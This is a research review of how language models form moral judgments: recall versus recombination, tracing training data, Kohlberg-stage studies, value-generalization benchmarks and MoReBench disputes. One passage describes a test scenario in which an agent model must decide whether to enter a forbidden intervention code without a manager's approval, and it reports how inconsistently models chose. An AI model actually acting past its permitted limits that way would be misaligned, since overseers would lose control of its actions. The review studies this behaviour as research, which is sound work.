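Researchers can study how a model arrived at a prediction about where decades of reflection would lead, even though nobody can score the prediction. The model may have used recall, recombination or extrapolation, or all three in one answer. In recall, it gives a judgment that its training data state for the question asked. In recombination, it combines stated premises, principles or argument patterns that the training data don't combine for that question. In extrapolation, it reaches a judgment found neither in stated positions nor in routine combinations of them.

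### Signs of each source

Four tests should give different results depending on the source of a judgment.

| Test | Recall | Recombination | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete documents and retrain | The judgment disappears with the texts that state it | The judgment survives that, but disappears with the texts that supply its premises or argument pattern | The judgment depends on broad knowledge, not on any one position or argument |
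| Reword the question | Unfamiliar wording can change the answer | The answer is stable if the model recognizes which premises apply | The answer changes only when relevant facts change |
| Ask about a case nobody has discussed | The model fails, or repeats the verdict on a similar famous case | The model does well if known principles settle the case | The model does well even where known principles conflict |
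| Raise objections | The model repeats published replies or gives way to any objection | The model drops the judgment if an objection defeats one of its premises | The model can also revise a principle and justify the change |

A single test can mislead. Millions of texts condemn torturing dogs, so a model would probably condemn it under almost any wording of the question, even if its developers had deleted thousands of those texts. It would pass the first two tests by recall alone. Cases that no one has discussed and new objections are better tests, but someone has to decide what counts as a good answer.

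Results on rewording can also be hard to interpret. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 13 open models moral dilemmas in six languages. The models' verdicts varied considerably by language, even though the translations mostly preserved the meaning. A weaker grasp of Hindi may explain much of the variation. On dilemmas judged by native speakers, the agreement score (1 is perfect) was 0.75 in English and only 0.32 in Hindi. If the models were instead recalling different opinions from texts in each language, they should agree with speakers of each language about equally well.

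### Tracing a judgment to training text

The simplest way to trace an answer is to look for its wording in the corpus. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data are public. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in 3.2 billion documents and keeps those that are long or contain unusual words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by relevance to the whole conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds because the tool uses a presorted index. In one test, a model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to Hobbit fan fiction.

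Farid and colleagues used OLMoTrace to compare 26,382 English moral reasoning answers from OLMo-2-32B with the model's training data, and found that about 3.1% of the text matched word for word. Correct and incorrect answers had nearly the same overlap, and the matches were mostly in the reasoning rather than the final verdict. The researchers conclude that the model abstracts from its training data instead of reproducing it.

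The 3.1% figure is good evidence against word-for-word copying but not against recall, because OLMoTrace, like an n-gram search, can miss paraphrases. The verdict may also be a single common word, such as "permissible". *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival tool on passages of more than 15 tokens after variables and functions were renamed, because each new name interrupted the match.

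Liu and colleagues warn that a match also doesn't show that the document caused the answer. *DataDignity* (2026), which presents a newer tracing tool, gives the same warning about its own rankings.

Influence functions address causation more directly. They estimate how much worse a model would predict an answer if a particular document had been missing from its training:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z')=\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta,z')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta,z)$$

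Here $z$ is the document, $z'$ is the question with its answer, $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Each gradient $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$ is the direction in which changing the weights increases the loss fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the document also makes the answer more likely. $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, and its inverse gives more weight to changes that would do little damage to the model's other predictions. Researchers approximate $H$ because computing it exactly is impractical for a large model.

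### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare recall of facts with simple mathematical reasoning. They gave each of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, 40 factual questions and 40 mathematics problems. They then ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer.

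For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematics problems, it appeared only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. A lack of answers in the corpus doesn't fully explain the mathematics result, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, the sample included documents with answers to intermediate steps, but these weren't among the top 500.

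The influential documents for mathematics often showed a method instead. When the larger model calculated the slope of a line between two points, the top 100 documents for each of the 20 problems included explanations or code for finding a slope. A document that was influential for one slope problem tended to be influential for others with different numbers. Control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly didn't show this pattern.

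This looks like a modest kind of recombination, in which a model applies a known procedure to new numbers. A moral equivalent would be applying a familiar principle, such as avoiding unnecessary suffering, to an animal that no text connects with that principle. However, Ruis and colleagues tested only elementary mathematics, and their sample of 2.5 billion tokens was a small part of the pretraining data, so the most important documents could have been outside it. The researchers think this is unlikely, but describe their results as evidence rather than proof.

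Later work raises doubts about the method. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained small models with and without the text that supports particular facts, then examined facts that only the models with the full text had learned. For models trained on Wikipedia, a method closely related to the one Ruis and colleagues used ranked many loosely related sentences highest. Only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. So a model may have learned an answer from documents that state it, even if the documents ranked most influential don't. But this problem should affect facts and mathematics alike, so it doesn't easily explain the large difference between them.

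*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that using only one kind of tracing method can give an incomplete picture. The most direct check is to retrain the model without the relevant documents. In a linguistics example described by Sindlinger and colleagues, Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus. Models trained on the rest still learned that such phrases are grammatical, apparently from related constructions. Researchers could do the same with a moral position by removing every text that states it but leaving its premises in the corpus.

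Deletion can make recall look like recombination if the filter misses some texts. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the supporting text from Wikipedia, accuracy on facts that the corpus had covered fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model could still choose some of the right answers by using related text or guessing common answers. Deleting a moral position that thousands of writers have expressed indirectly would be much harder.

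### Where a model's views on animals come from

Animal welfare is one of the few moral subjects on which researchers have tried tracing and retraining. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied passages about animal welfare that volunteers had added to Wikipedia. They finetuned a small Llama model on 118 of these passages and 118 random ones from Wikipedia, then estimated how much each passage influenced the model's predictions for animal-welfare questions. In each of five runs, the ten most influential passages were all ones the volunteers had added. The random passages had nothing to do with animal welfare, which makes this result less impressive. The experiment also measured only how well the model predicted text, not whether its moral judgments changed.

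Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, tested judgments with 50 pairs of answers they wrote to questions about animals. In each pair, one answer favored animal welfare, and the other acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion in nearly the same vocabulary. Two base models already assigned higher probability to the pro-animal answer in 48 of the 50 pairs, so they had apparently acquired the preference in pretraining.

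The researchers then finetuned the models on sets of 100 short passages that differed in style. The smaller model preferred the pro-animal answers more strongly after training on confident claims than after training on tentative ones. One confident passage only reports that sensors have "conclusively confirmed" that an animal is trapped in a ventilation shaft. This gives no reason to care about the animal, so the change doesn't seem to come from moral reflection. The difference between confident and tentative claims nearly vanished in a model seven times larger, although most other style differences still had effects in the same direction.

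Another test gave a very different impression of models' views. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 chatbot models on about a thousand statements that treat animals as less important because of their species. On average, the models recognized 86% of the statements as speciesist but called only 34% morally wrong. They condemned fur more often than meat, in line with common Western attitudes. The models and questions differed from those in Brazilek and Dunn's experiment, so the results don't contradict each other. But before investigating where a model's view of animals came from, a researcher has to establish that the model has one stable view.

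A model may pick up a view from text that never states it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that models trained on people's reactions took on the underlying beliefs, such as the belief that one is worthless. Similarly, a corpus full of stories about people rescuing bees from swimming pools might make a model more concerned about insects, even if none of the stories discusses insects' moral standing. This would be somewhere between recall and recombination, and a search for stated positions would miss the stories.

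Later training can also supply a view. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) trained models on synthetic documents meant to instil compassion for animals. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) generated training data using instructions which state that sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pain, likely extends to insects. But *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that pretraining's effects on values were hard to override. Anyone tracing a moral judgment therefore has to search both the pretraining corpus and the finetuning data.

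### What would people conclude about insects?

Suppose a researcher asks a model what people would think about the moral standing of insects after decades of informed reflection. A being has moral standing if its interests matter for its own sake.

The model could answer from recall that people would give insects some protection because insects may be conscious, a position that has been in print for decades. In 1988, the entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood argued that people should avoid killing insects or causing them substantial pain when they can do so with little or no sacrifice. Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024) covers a declaration by biologists and philosophers that there is "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in insects. The model could also recall a more cautious view, such as Peter Singer's 2016 argument that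 a campaign for insect rights would be premature.

A more elaborate answer might be that insects are so numerous that their interests could outweigh those of larger animals. The announcement of *Talk by Jeff Sebo, New York University* already includes the question of whether enough insects could matter more than a small number of elephants, so the answer may not be the product of long reflection, even though it can sound like it.

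To test recombination, the researcher needs a question that nobody has discussed. For example, the researcher could ask about a company that breeds two kinds of fly for animal feed. One kind tends its wounds but lives for a day, and the other ignores injuries but can learn to avoid places where it was hurt. If the company can stop farming only one kind, which should it be? The model could answer by combining published ideas about evidence of pain, length of life and caution under uncertainty, even if no text had applied them to these flies.

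Extrapolation is harder to illustrate, because publishing an example makes it available for recall. Philosophers have discussed even the idea that an individual ant's moral importance may depend on its role in a colony. But published work doesn't settle how people would eventually respond to the argument from numbers. Many people accept that insects might suffer, that suffering matters whoever experiences it and that more suffering is worse. Together, these claims suggest that insects could matter more than all of humanity. After long reflection, people might accept this conclusion, ignore very small probabilities of suffering or decide that suffering doesn't add up across individuals. Each of these responses is already in print. A model that could predict which one people would choose, and how their choice would depend on new evidence, would be extrapolating.

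Several experiments could help separate these explanations:

- Researchers could train one model on a normal corpus and another on a corpus without texts that discuss the moral standing of insects. The second corpus would keep insect biology and arguments about fish and crabs. If only the first model predicted that people would come to protect insects, recall would be the likely explanation.
- They could describe an insect's behavior and nervous system without naming it. A model that had only memorized opinions about "insects" might give a different answer.
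- They could add invented evidence that flies can't feel pain but bees can. The prediction should then change for flies and not for bees.
- They could raise both good and bad objections that nobody has published. A model that abandons its answer in response to every objection isn't showing that it can revise its views well.

Even if a model passed all these tests, it could be wrong about what people would conclude after decades of reflection. The tests would show that it uses relevant considerations flexibly, but people might weigh those considerations differently.

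### The missing comparison

SGR, the measure from the easy-to-hard experiments, needs a model trained on correct answers to hard questions. Applying it to values would mean training one model on the results of short reflection and another on the results of long reflection, then scoring both against what people concluded after long reflection. There are no correct training examples and no answer key for decades of reflection by everyone concerned, so none of the three accuracies in the formula can be calculated.

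Everyday moral questions are different because people can label them. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, had four models label moral judgments by searching for labels that fitted together. Finetuning on these labels worked at least as well as finetuning on human labels. But the comparison was possible only because people had already answered the questions, so the models may have recalled those answers.

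Researchers could extend the comparison by asking some people to consider unpublished moral problems for an hour and others to consider them for a week. Suppose a model predicts the week-long group's conclusions with 60% accuracy before finetuning, 68% after training on hour-long results from other problems, and 70% after training on week-long ones. Training on the hour-long results would then produce 8 of the 10 percentage points gained by training on the week-long ones, an SGR of 80%. This would be evidence about generalizing from an hour of thought to a week, but it wouldn't test the step from a week to several decades.

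There may not be a single correct answer to predict. Two physicists who correctly solve the particle-in-a-box problem get the same result, but two groups that reflect on insects for thirty years might reach different conclusions because they read different books first or had different ideas about how to reflect. If separate groups disagreed after a week, researchers could at least measure how much. Chance differences in the process would limit how precisely a model could be expected to predict one group's conclusions.

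### Human philosophers also recombine

The line between recombination and extrapolation depends on which combinations count as routine, which is a matter of degree. Carlsmith describes one task of philosophers as systematizing human concepts to clarify how they apply to unusual cases. Much of this work is recombination. Singer's argument about the drowning child starts from a judgment that nearly everyone shares and a principle that many people find plausible. Its originality lies in joining them and accepting a demanding conclusion about charity. Dismissing a model's argument just because its parts were familiar would be unfair.

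Mathematicians could check that the old ideas behind the 3SUM algorithm worked together, but in ethics, familiar premises often support incompatible conclusions, as they do about insects, and a model can produce a good argument for each. These arguments are useful, but predicting which one people would accept on reflection requires a further ability. Whether that ability works on new cases matters more than whether it is called extrapolation or very skilled recombination.

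According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), the dispute over whether models have human-like capacities or only match patterns reflects long-standing disagreements about language and cognition. Researchers can test whether a model predicts people's conclusions about unpublished problems without settling those disagreements.

### Do models already match a day's reflection?

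Some people think that current models are already good at short reflection. In a reply to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, a post about how training shapes an AI's motivations, one reader guessed that Claude 4 Opus's moral judgments about the future were closer to those the post's author would reach after a day's thought than most people's would be after a day's thought of their own. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* describes a more ambitious possibility, in which upgraded versions of current models make competent philosophical decisions without solving every philosophical problem.

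The reader's guess is plausible, but if it is true, recall could be the reason. The author writes publicly about ethics and AI, and so do many people with similar views. A model trained on their work could easily be closer to his considered judgments than a random person who had read none of it. The comparison would be more informative if he had spent the day on a new problem and kept his conclusions private.

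Researchers would also need to check whether the model predicted the *change* in his views. If people keep their initial answer to 85% of moral questions after a day's thought, a model that always predicts no change will be right 85% of the time, even if it has learned nothing about how reflection changes people's views.

The same reader was less optimistic about longer reflection, and put the probability at about 70% that most people would eventually end up closer to the author than to Claude. The reader's reason was that humans share underlying social feelings that continue to guide them as they think. Another reader replied that models can also consult moral intuitions repeatedly, and that people learn much of their morality from culture. If the first reader is right, a model could match people well after a day of reflection and then diverge from them. A comment in *AI doing philosophy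 AI generating hands* raises the related worry that progress on easier philosophical problems could give people a false sense of security about harder ones.

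## Experiments on whether models reason morally or imitate moral writing

A model can answer a moral question well and give sensible reasons simply because its training data contain many good answers to similar questions. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) addresses this problem by distinguishing moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them based on morally relevant considerations.

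Much of the praise for models' ethics is about their performance. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the paper, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of humans, including the *New York Times* ethics columnist. He thinks this shows only that the advice sounds plausible.

### The facsimile problem

Haas and colleagues call the risk of mistaking imitation for competence the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) summarizes it as the risk that a model may copy the surface form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. The simplest way for a model to produce such a copy is by recalling training text. May's claim that models have essentially memorized the entire internet is an exaggeration, but well-known moral test questions and experts'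 comments on them are the kind of text that a training corpus contains many times over.

The argument from short to long reflection requires more than competence in this sense. A nurse who refuses to lie to a patient because the patient has a right to know is morally competent, even if she learned that principle in school. Her competence doesn't require her to go beyond what anyone has written. But a model that lacks even this kind of competence would have little except stored conclusions to apply to a new question.

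Haas and colleagues propose adversarial tests that use cases the model has not seen, where the answer that seems obvious is wrong. Their example involves artificial insemination and a father who is also a half-brother. Moore and Gottlieb give two similar cases in *Moral evaluations*, a set of slides for a Stanford class. A couple want a child, but the husband is infertile and doesn't know it. In one version, his father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it. In the other, his father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with full disclosure and everyone's consent. Either way, the husband would be the genetic half-brother of the child he raises. A model that reacts to the resemblance to incest might condemn both, while one that responds to deception and consent would treat them very differently.

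In other tests, researchers look for positive evidence of competence by changing one detail at a time and checking that the model's answer changes when the detail matters and stays the same when it doesn't. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. The question's format should not matter either, but Haas and colleagues cite an experiment in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

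These tests can detect recall only while they are unpublished, and the half-brother case has now been published. The tests also have no single set of correct answers, because customs and norms differ between cultures. Haas and colleagues suggest that this may require a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

### Thirteen models and six famous dilemmas

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers some of the most direct evidence that models imitate moral writing. The study used psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in six stages. People appeal to punishment and self-interest at Stages 1 and 2, to social expectations and rules at Stages 3 and 4, and to abstract principles such as universal rights at Stages 5 and 6.

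The researchers gave 13 models six classic dilemmas. One was the Heinz dilemma, about a man who considers stealing a drug he can't afford in order to save his wife. Each model answered three times under each of three prompts: a plain question, a request to reason step by step, and an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Other language models then assigned stages to the more than 600 answers.

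| Stage | Models' answers | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

86% of the answers were at Stages 5 and 6, compared with about 20% for people. The dilemma made little difference to the average stage, which was 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food and 5.61 for the trolley problem. The prompts had no statistically significant effect. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion weights, averaged 5.17.

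Kasat and colleagues conclude that models give "logically indistinguishable" responses to different problems, but a stage describes only the kind of reason in an answer. An appeal to the right to life in the Heinz dilemma would be at the same stage as an appeal to a duty of honesty in a dilemma about a doctor. They also cite a correlation above 0.90 across dilemmas, but the version they used, ICC(3,1), leaves out any effect a dilemma has on all models equally. The correlation would have been the same if the trolley problem had lowered every model's score by two stages.

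Their other main finding is that some models' reasons didn't match their choices. Overall, reasons and choices were fairly closely associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave Stage 5–6 reasons for choices that the researchers considered more typical of Stages 3–4. This shouldn't happen if a model really chose for the reasons it gives. However, it is hard to assign a stage to a choice alone. In Kohlberg's theory, people at any stage can say that Heinz should steal the drug or that he shouldn't, and their stage depends on their reasons.

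Kasat and colleagues call their explanation moral ventriloquism. They suggest that alignment training, the finetuning that makes models helpful and harmless, teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the underlying reasoning. They acknowledge that they inferred this from correlations and have not proven the cause. They add that the explanation may be circular, because alignment training rewards the same appeals to rights and principles that define Kohlberg's highest stages.

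As a partial check, they point to a Qwen model finetuned for programming, which used a sparser moral vocabulary. They say it also had lower stage scores, but it averaged 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of a general Qwen model of about the same size. A better check would include base models, which haven't had alignment training. Pretraining could produce much of the pattern by itself, because most people never publish their views on the Heinz dilemma, and those who write about such dilemmas tend to be philosophers, psychologists and students who argue from principles.

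The experiment can't distinguish recall from moral reasoning, since none of the dilemmas was new. Textbooks print sample answers to the Heinz dilemma for each stage, so a model that had memorized them could score at Stage 6 without reasoning from principles.

### New scenarios in different words

Libert and colleagues used three new scenarios instead of famous cases. In each, a model acts as an agent. In one, it monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to enter an intervention code, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. The other two concern selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer and answering a question about a financial company's data policies.

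The researchers wrote each scenario in five different wordings and at five levels of severity. The leak, for example, ranged from a contained breach to one that would poison a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They ran each combination 100 times. In the main version of each scenario, they counted both choices as defensible, so they did not need an answer key. Instead, they asked whether the model

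- made the same choice when only the wording changed;
- moved steadily in one direction, if at all, as the stakes rose;
- chose predictably and not at random;
- took the better option in added versions where everyone affected preferred it and the authorities allowed it.

None of the nine frontier models tested behaved coherently in all three scenarios. At a single level of severity, rewording alone changed how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points. With 100 runs per wording, chance typically moves a rate of 50% by only about 5 points.

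That figure is the largest shift, not a typical one, and the scenarios were meant to be close calls, so a small change could alter the decision. Still, a model that chose for moral reasons should not reverse its choices almost completely when those reasons stay the same.

No model could have recalled a verdict on these scenarios, but the experiment doesn't show whether models relied on related texts. Different wordings may have cued different familiar stories, such as ones about whistleblowers or disobedient machines. Passing the test wouldn't rule out recall either, because a model that had memorized the rule "always wait for a human" would give the same verdict whatever the wording.

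In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes a related experiment. His group wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements in which something that matters steadily increases, such as the number of lives saved. They had models choose between each statement and each of 30 unrelated ones. A coherent model should choose a statement at least as often as it chooses those lower on the ladder. A base model was coherent about 10% of the time, and the best models 70–80%. The models seemed less coherent on subjects further from their alignment training. Lazar suspects that on such subjects they fall back on the base model's inconsistent views, though his group has not tested this yet. If he is right, models would be least reliable on the unfamiliar questions for which people would most want to predict the results of long reflection.

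### Deep values and surface features

To predict what a person would value on reflection, a model has to work out the reasons for the person's choices. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of them are family doctors. An assistant that understood this preference would recommend any doctor who explains things well, but one that had learned only the pattern in specialty would recommend family doctors.

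Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) turned this problem into an experiment in *Deep Value Benchmark*. They took deep values from two well-known lists, including justice, keeping promises, tradition and not harming others, and paired them with features that people had rated as shallow, such as formal or informal language. They first showed a model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an invented user. The user might, for example, always prefer an option that combined not harming others with formal language over one that combined justice with informal language. Either the value or the style could explain all of these choices.

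The researchers then swapped the styles. The model had to predict whether the same user would choose avoiding harm in informal language or justice in formal language. The deep value generalization rate (DVGR) is the share of test questions on which the model follows the value:

$$\text{DVGR}=\frac{N_{\text{value}}}{N_{\text{value}}+N_{\text{style}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{value}}$ is the number of predictions that keep the user's earlier value and give up the style, and $N_{\text{style}}$ is the number that do the opposite. Random guessing gives 0.50. Across nine models and about 105,000 answers, the rate was 0.30, so the models followed the style 70% of the time. All nine models scored below chance, between 0.23 and 0.40. Extra examples didn't help, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Reasoning step by step lowered the rate to 0.25, apparently because the models often mentioned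 the surface features. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the rate only to 0.33.

The rate also depended on the value. It was 0.51 for tradition, 0.42 for universalism, and lowest for self-improvement and fidelity (which includes keeping promises).

A low score doesn't necessarily mean the model made a mistake, since the user's past choices fit both explanations equally well and some people do care about style. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value is not always reasonable and that a perfect link between values and styles is a worst case. They did not report how people do on the same task. In a separate check, people correctly predicted 91% of choices, but they had been told which value the user preferred. Models also did well when told which values the options expressed, so they seem to have difficulty inferring a value from examples.

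The choices were generated for the experiment and the users were fictional, so no corpus contained the answers. But the benchmark can't detect whether a model is recalling published ethics. A low score shows that a model followed a surface pattern in its prompt, which even a model that had memorized every book on justice could do.

The result weakens the hope, raised in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, that models could infer a person's unknown values from known ones. The newest models tested were from April 2025, and current ones may do better. But larger models did no better than smaller ones, so general progress won't necessarily fix the problem.

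### What models notice when nobody points it out

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations may not adequately test the moral reasoning that real situations require. One reason is that written dilemmas leave out most irrelevant details. Someone who comes across an injured stranger has to notice the injury and ignore details such as the weather, which a written dilemma might not mention.

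*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments. In the first, six models and a group of non-experts responded to 12 cases from published collections. For each case, they identified the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and identified what further information would be useful. Another 590 people then compared pairs of responses without being told which ones came from models.

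The second experiment used 12 new cases from an unpublished database. GPT-4o reworded them to remove morally loaded language that might hint at an answer. The earlier version of the paper, *Discerning What Matters* (2025), says the new cases also deliberately included irrelevant details. This time, professional philosophers answered too.

The researchers analyzed the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each participant a skill score $\beta$. The probability that judges prefer participant $i$ to participant $j$ is

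$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

With the non-experts' score set to zero, the results for identifying relevant features convert to these chances of beating a non-expert's answer:

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
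| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. It was a reversal for Claude and DeepSeek, but most of the differences are modest. On the new cases, three of the six models were significantly worse than people at finding relevant features and two were worse at weighting them. None was significantly worse at explaining why the features mattered or at reaching a conclusion.

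The human answers had an advantage because the researchers chose the best response for each case from several. The philosophers didn't outperform the non-experts on any measure. Perhaps training in philosophy doesn't help much with everyday dilemmas, or perhaps the judges, who were ordinary people, didn't recognize better analysis.

Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that memory could explain the models' success on the published cases. The new cases rule that out, but they also lack the helpful cues in the published cases' wording, so the experiment can't show which change caused the drop in performance. Separating the two effects would require testing both published and new cases, each with and without the cues.

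Still, the second experiment provides some evidence against simple recall. No corpus contained an analysis of the new cases, yet most models' explanations and conclusions were about as good as people's. The models may have been applying familiar principles to new facts, which would be recombination.

Lazar, a co-author, now considers 12 cases too few. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* he describes a follow-up with 1,000 generated cases. His group compared the morally relevant features a model identified in each case with and without added distractions. The lists were largely the same, and Lazar says that finding such features in short texts "basically seems solved". Unlike the earlier experiment, this test separates the effect of distraction from that of novelty. But it mainly measures whether distractions change the model's answer, so a model that missed the same important feature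 in both versions would still look consistent.

### Checklists by philosophers and models

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) makes the more optimistic case. Its main target is MoReBench, a larger test than Kilov and colleagues' experiment. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) presents the test as a way to evaluate the process of moral reasoning. It has 1,000 dilemmas, 500 of them public. For each one, philosophers wrote a rubric, a checklist of points that a good analysis should make or avoid. Even strong models met only about 60–75% of the weighted criteria in their free-form analyses.

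Zhu and Lazar object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. A philosopher who writes a checklist tries to include everything important, while a good analysis may focus on a few points. They therefore had models write checklists using the same instructions as the philosophers. An automated judge decided which of the philosophers' points also appeared in each model's list.

| Model | Philosophers' points covered by its checklist | Score of its free-form analysis |
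|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The small models did surprisingly well. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, covered more points than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that even small models have enough moral knowledge. It could also mean that the test is too easy to reveal differences in reasoning, especially since the same small models did much worse when they had to write an actual analysis.

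Some of the coverage may come from longer checklists. In a random sample of 100 cases, the philosophers' checklists had about 23 points on average and GPT-5.4's had about 36, and a longer list has more chances to match. Length can't explain all of it, since Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote about 23 points per case. Measured coverage also depends on the matching method. When Zhu and Lazar compared embeddings across all 500 public cases, only about 54% of the philosophers' points had a close match, though this method can miss matches between points that are worded differently.

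They also looked at points that only one side made. On 100 cases chosen to favor the philosophers, the models still had 2.26 times as many unique points. But many of these were about how to reason, such as connecting reasons to the conclusion or separating facts from assumptions. The philosophers' unique points were more often about consequences. In one case, a journalist must decide whether to write about a band whose singer faces misconduct allegations. Only the philosopher noted that another journalist might write the article anyway and that the rest of the band may be blameless. GPT-5.4 added another good point, that the journalist's lifelong love of the band could be a source of bias.

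Zhu and Lazar argue that MoReBench's low scores were partly due to its checklists. Under MoReBench's own instructions, a criterion should not depend on one line of argument, but GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the philosophers' criteria did. After models rewrote those criteria, the average score for free-form analyses rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. For example, one criterion required an answer to explain that refusing medication leaves a therapist with "an unclear path forward". The new version required only that the answer address the practical implications of refusing.

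The change follows the benchmark's rules but makes the test easier. After the change, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%. Specific criteria can unfairly penalize a good answer that takes a different approach, but they can also show whether a model has thought about the particular case.

The two sides of the dispute measured different things:

| | Kilov and colleagues, second experiment | Zhu and Lazar, checklist comparison |
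|---|---|---|
| Cases | 12 new ones, with moral cues removed | 100 from MoReBench, with the dilemma already set out |
| Task | Analyze the case | Write a checklist for grading analyses |
| Measure | Which of two answers people preferred | How many of the philosophers' points the model covered |
| Models | Older, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Newer, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, plus four small ones |

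Both results could therefore be correct. A model may know which considerations are relevant to a dilemma when the dilemma is stated, yet fail to notice a dilemma in an ordinary story. The newer models may also be better at both tasks.

Zhu and Lazar's comparison can't detect recall. Lazar says the MoReBench dilemmas came from existing collections, so models may have been trained on them or on discussions of them, and half the philosophers' checklists have been public since the benchmark's release. Zhu and Lazar say their results don't settle whether models make moral judgments for the right reasons, and that a model could do well at this task but fail in messier situations.

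### Why a good checklist fits both explanations

A model could produce a good checklist by working out how each fact of a case affects the people involved, or by recognizing the topic and listing the considerations people usually raise about it. Someone who has read a few articles on whistleblowing can list loyalty, public harm, legal protection and the risk of retaliation before hearing any details of a case. Expert checklists consist largely of such considerations because experts agree that they matter, which is also why these considerations are common in print.

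High coverage therefore barely favors one explanation over the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a model that reasons from the facts has a 95% chance of covering at least 83% of the experts' points, and a model that recalls standard considerations has a 90% chance. Coverage that high would multiply the odds in favor of reasoning by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Low coverage would have been more informative because it would have counted against both explanations.

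Researchers could estimate how much of the coverage is generic by scoring a model's checklist for one dilemma against the philosophers' checklist for another. If a model's list about whistleblowing covered half the philosophers' points about a family inheritance, a large part of the 83–89% coverage would come from points that apply to almost any dilemma.

Researchers could also change a case so that a standard consideration no longer applies. In one MoReBench dilemma, a student wants to take a German shepherd to college and thinks about buying an online letter that certifies it as an emotional support animal. The philosopher's checklist includes whether a small dormitory room is suitable for a large dog. Researchers could rewrite the case so that the dog lives on a farm next to the campus and the student wants the letter only to take it into the library. If a model still warned about the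 small room, it would be listing what people usually say about dogs in dormitories. If it instead dropped this point and considered other people in the library, including those with allergies or a fear of dogs, it would be responding to the facts of the new case.

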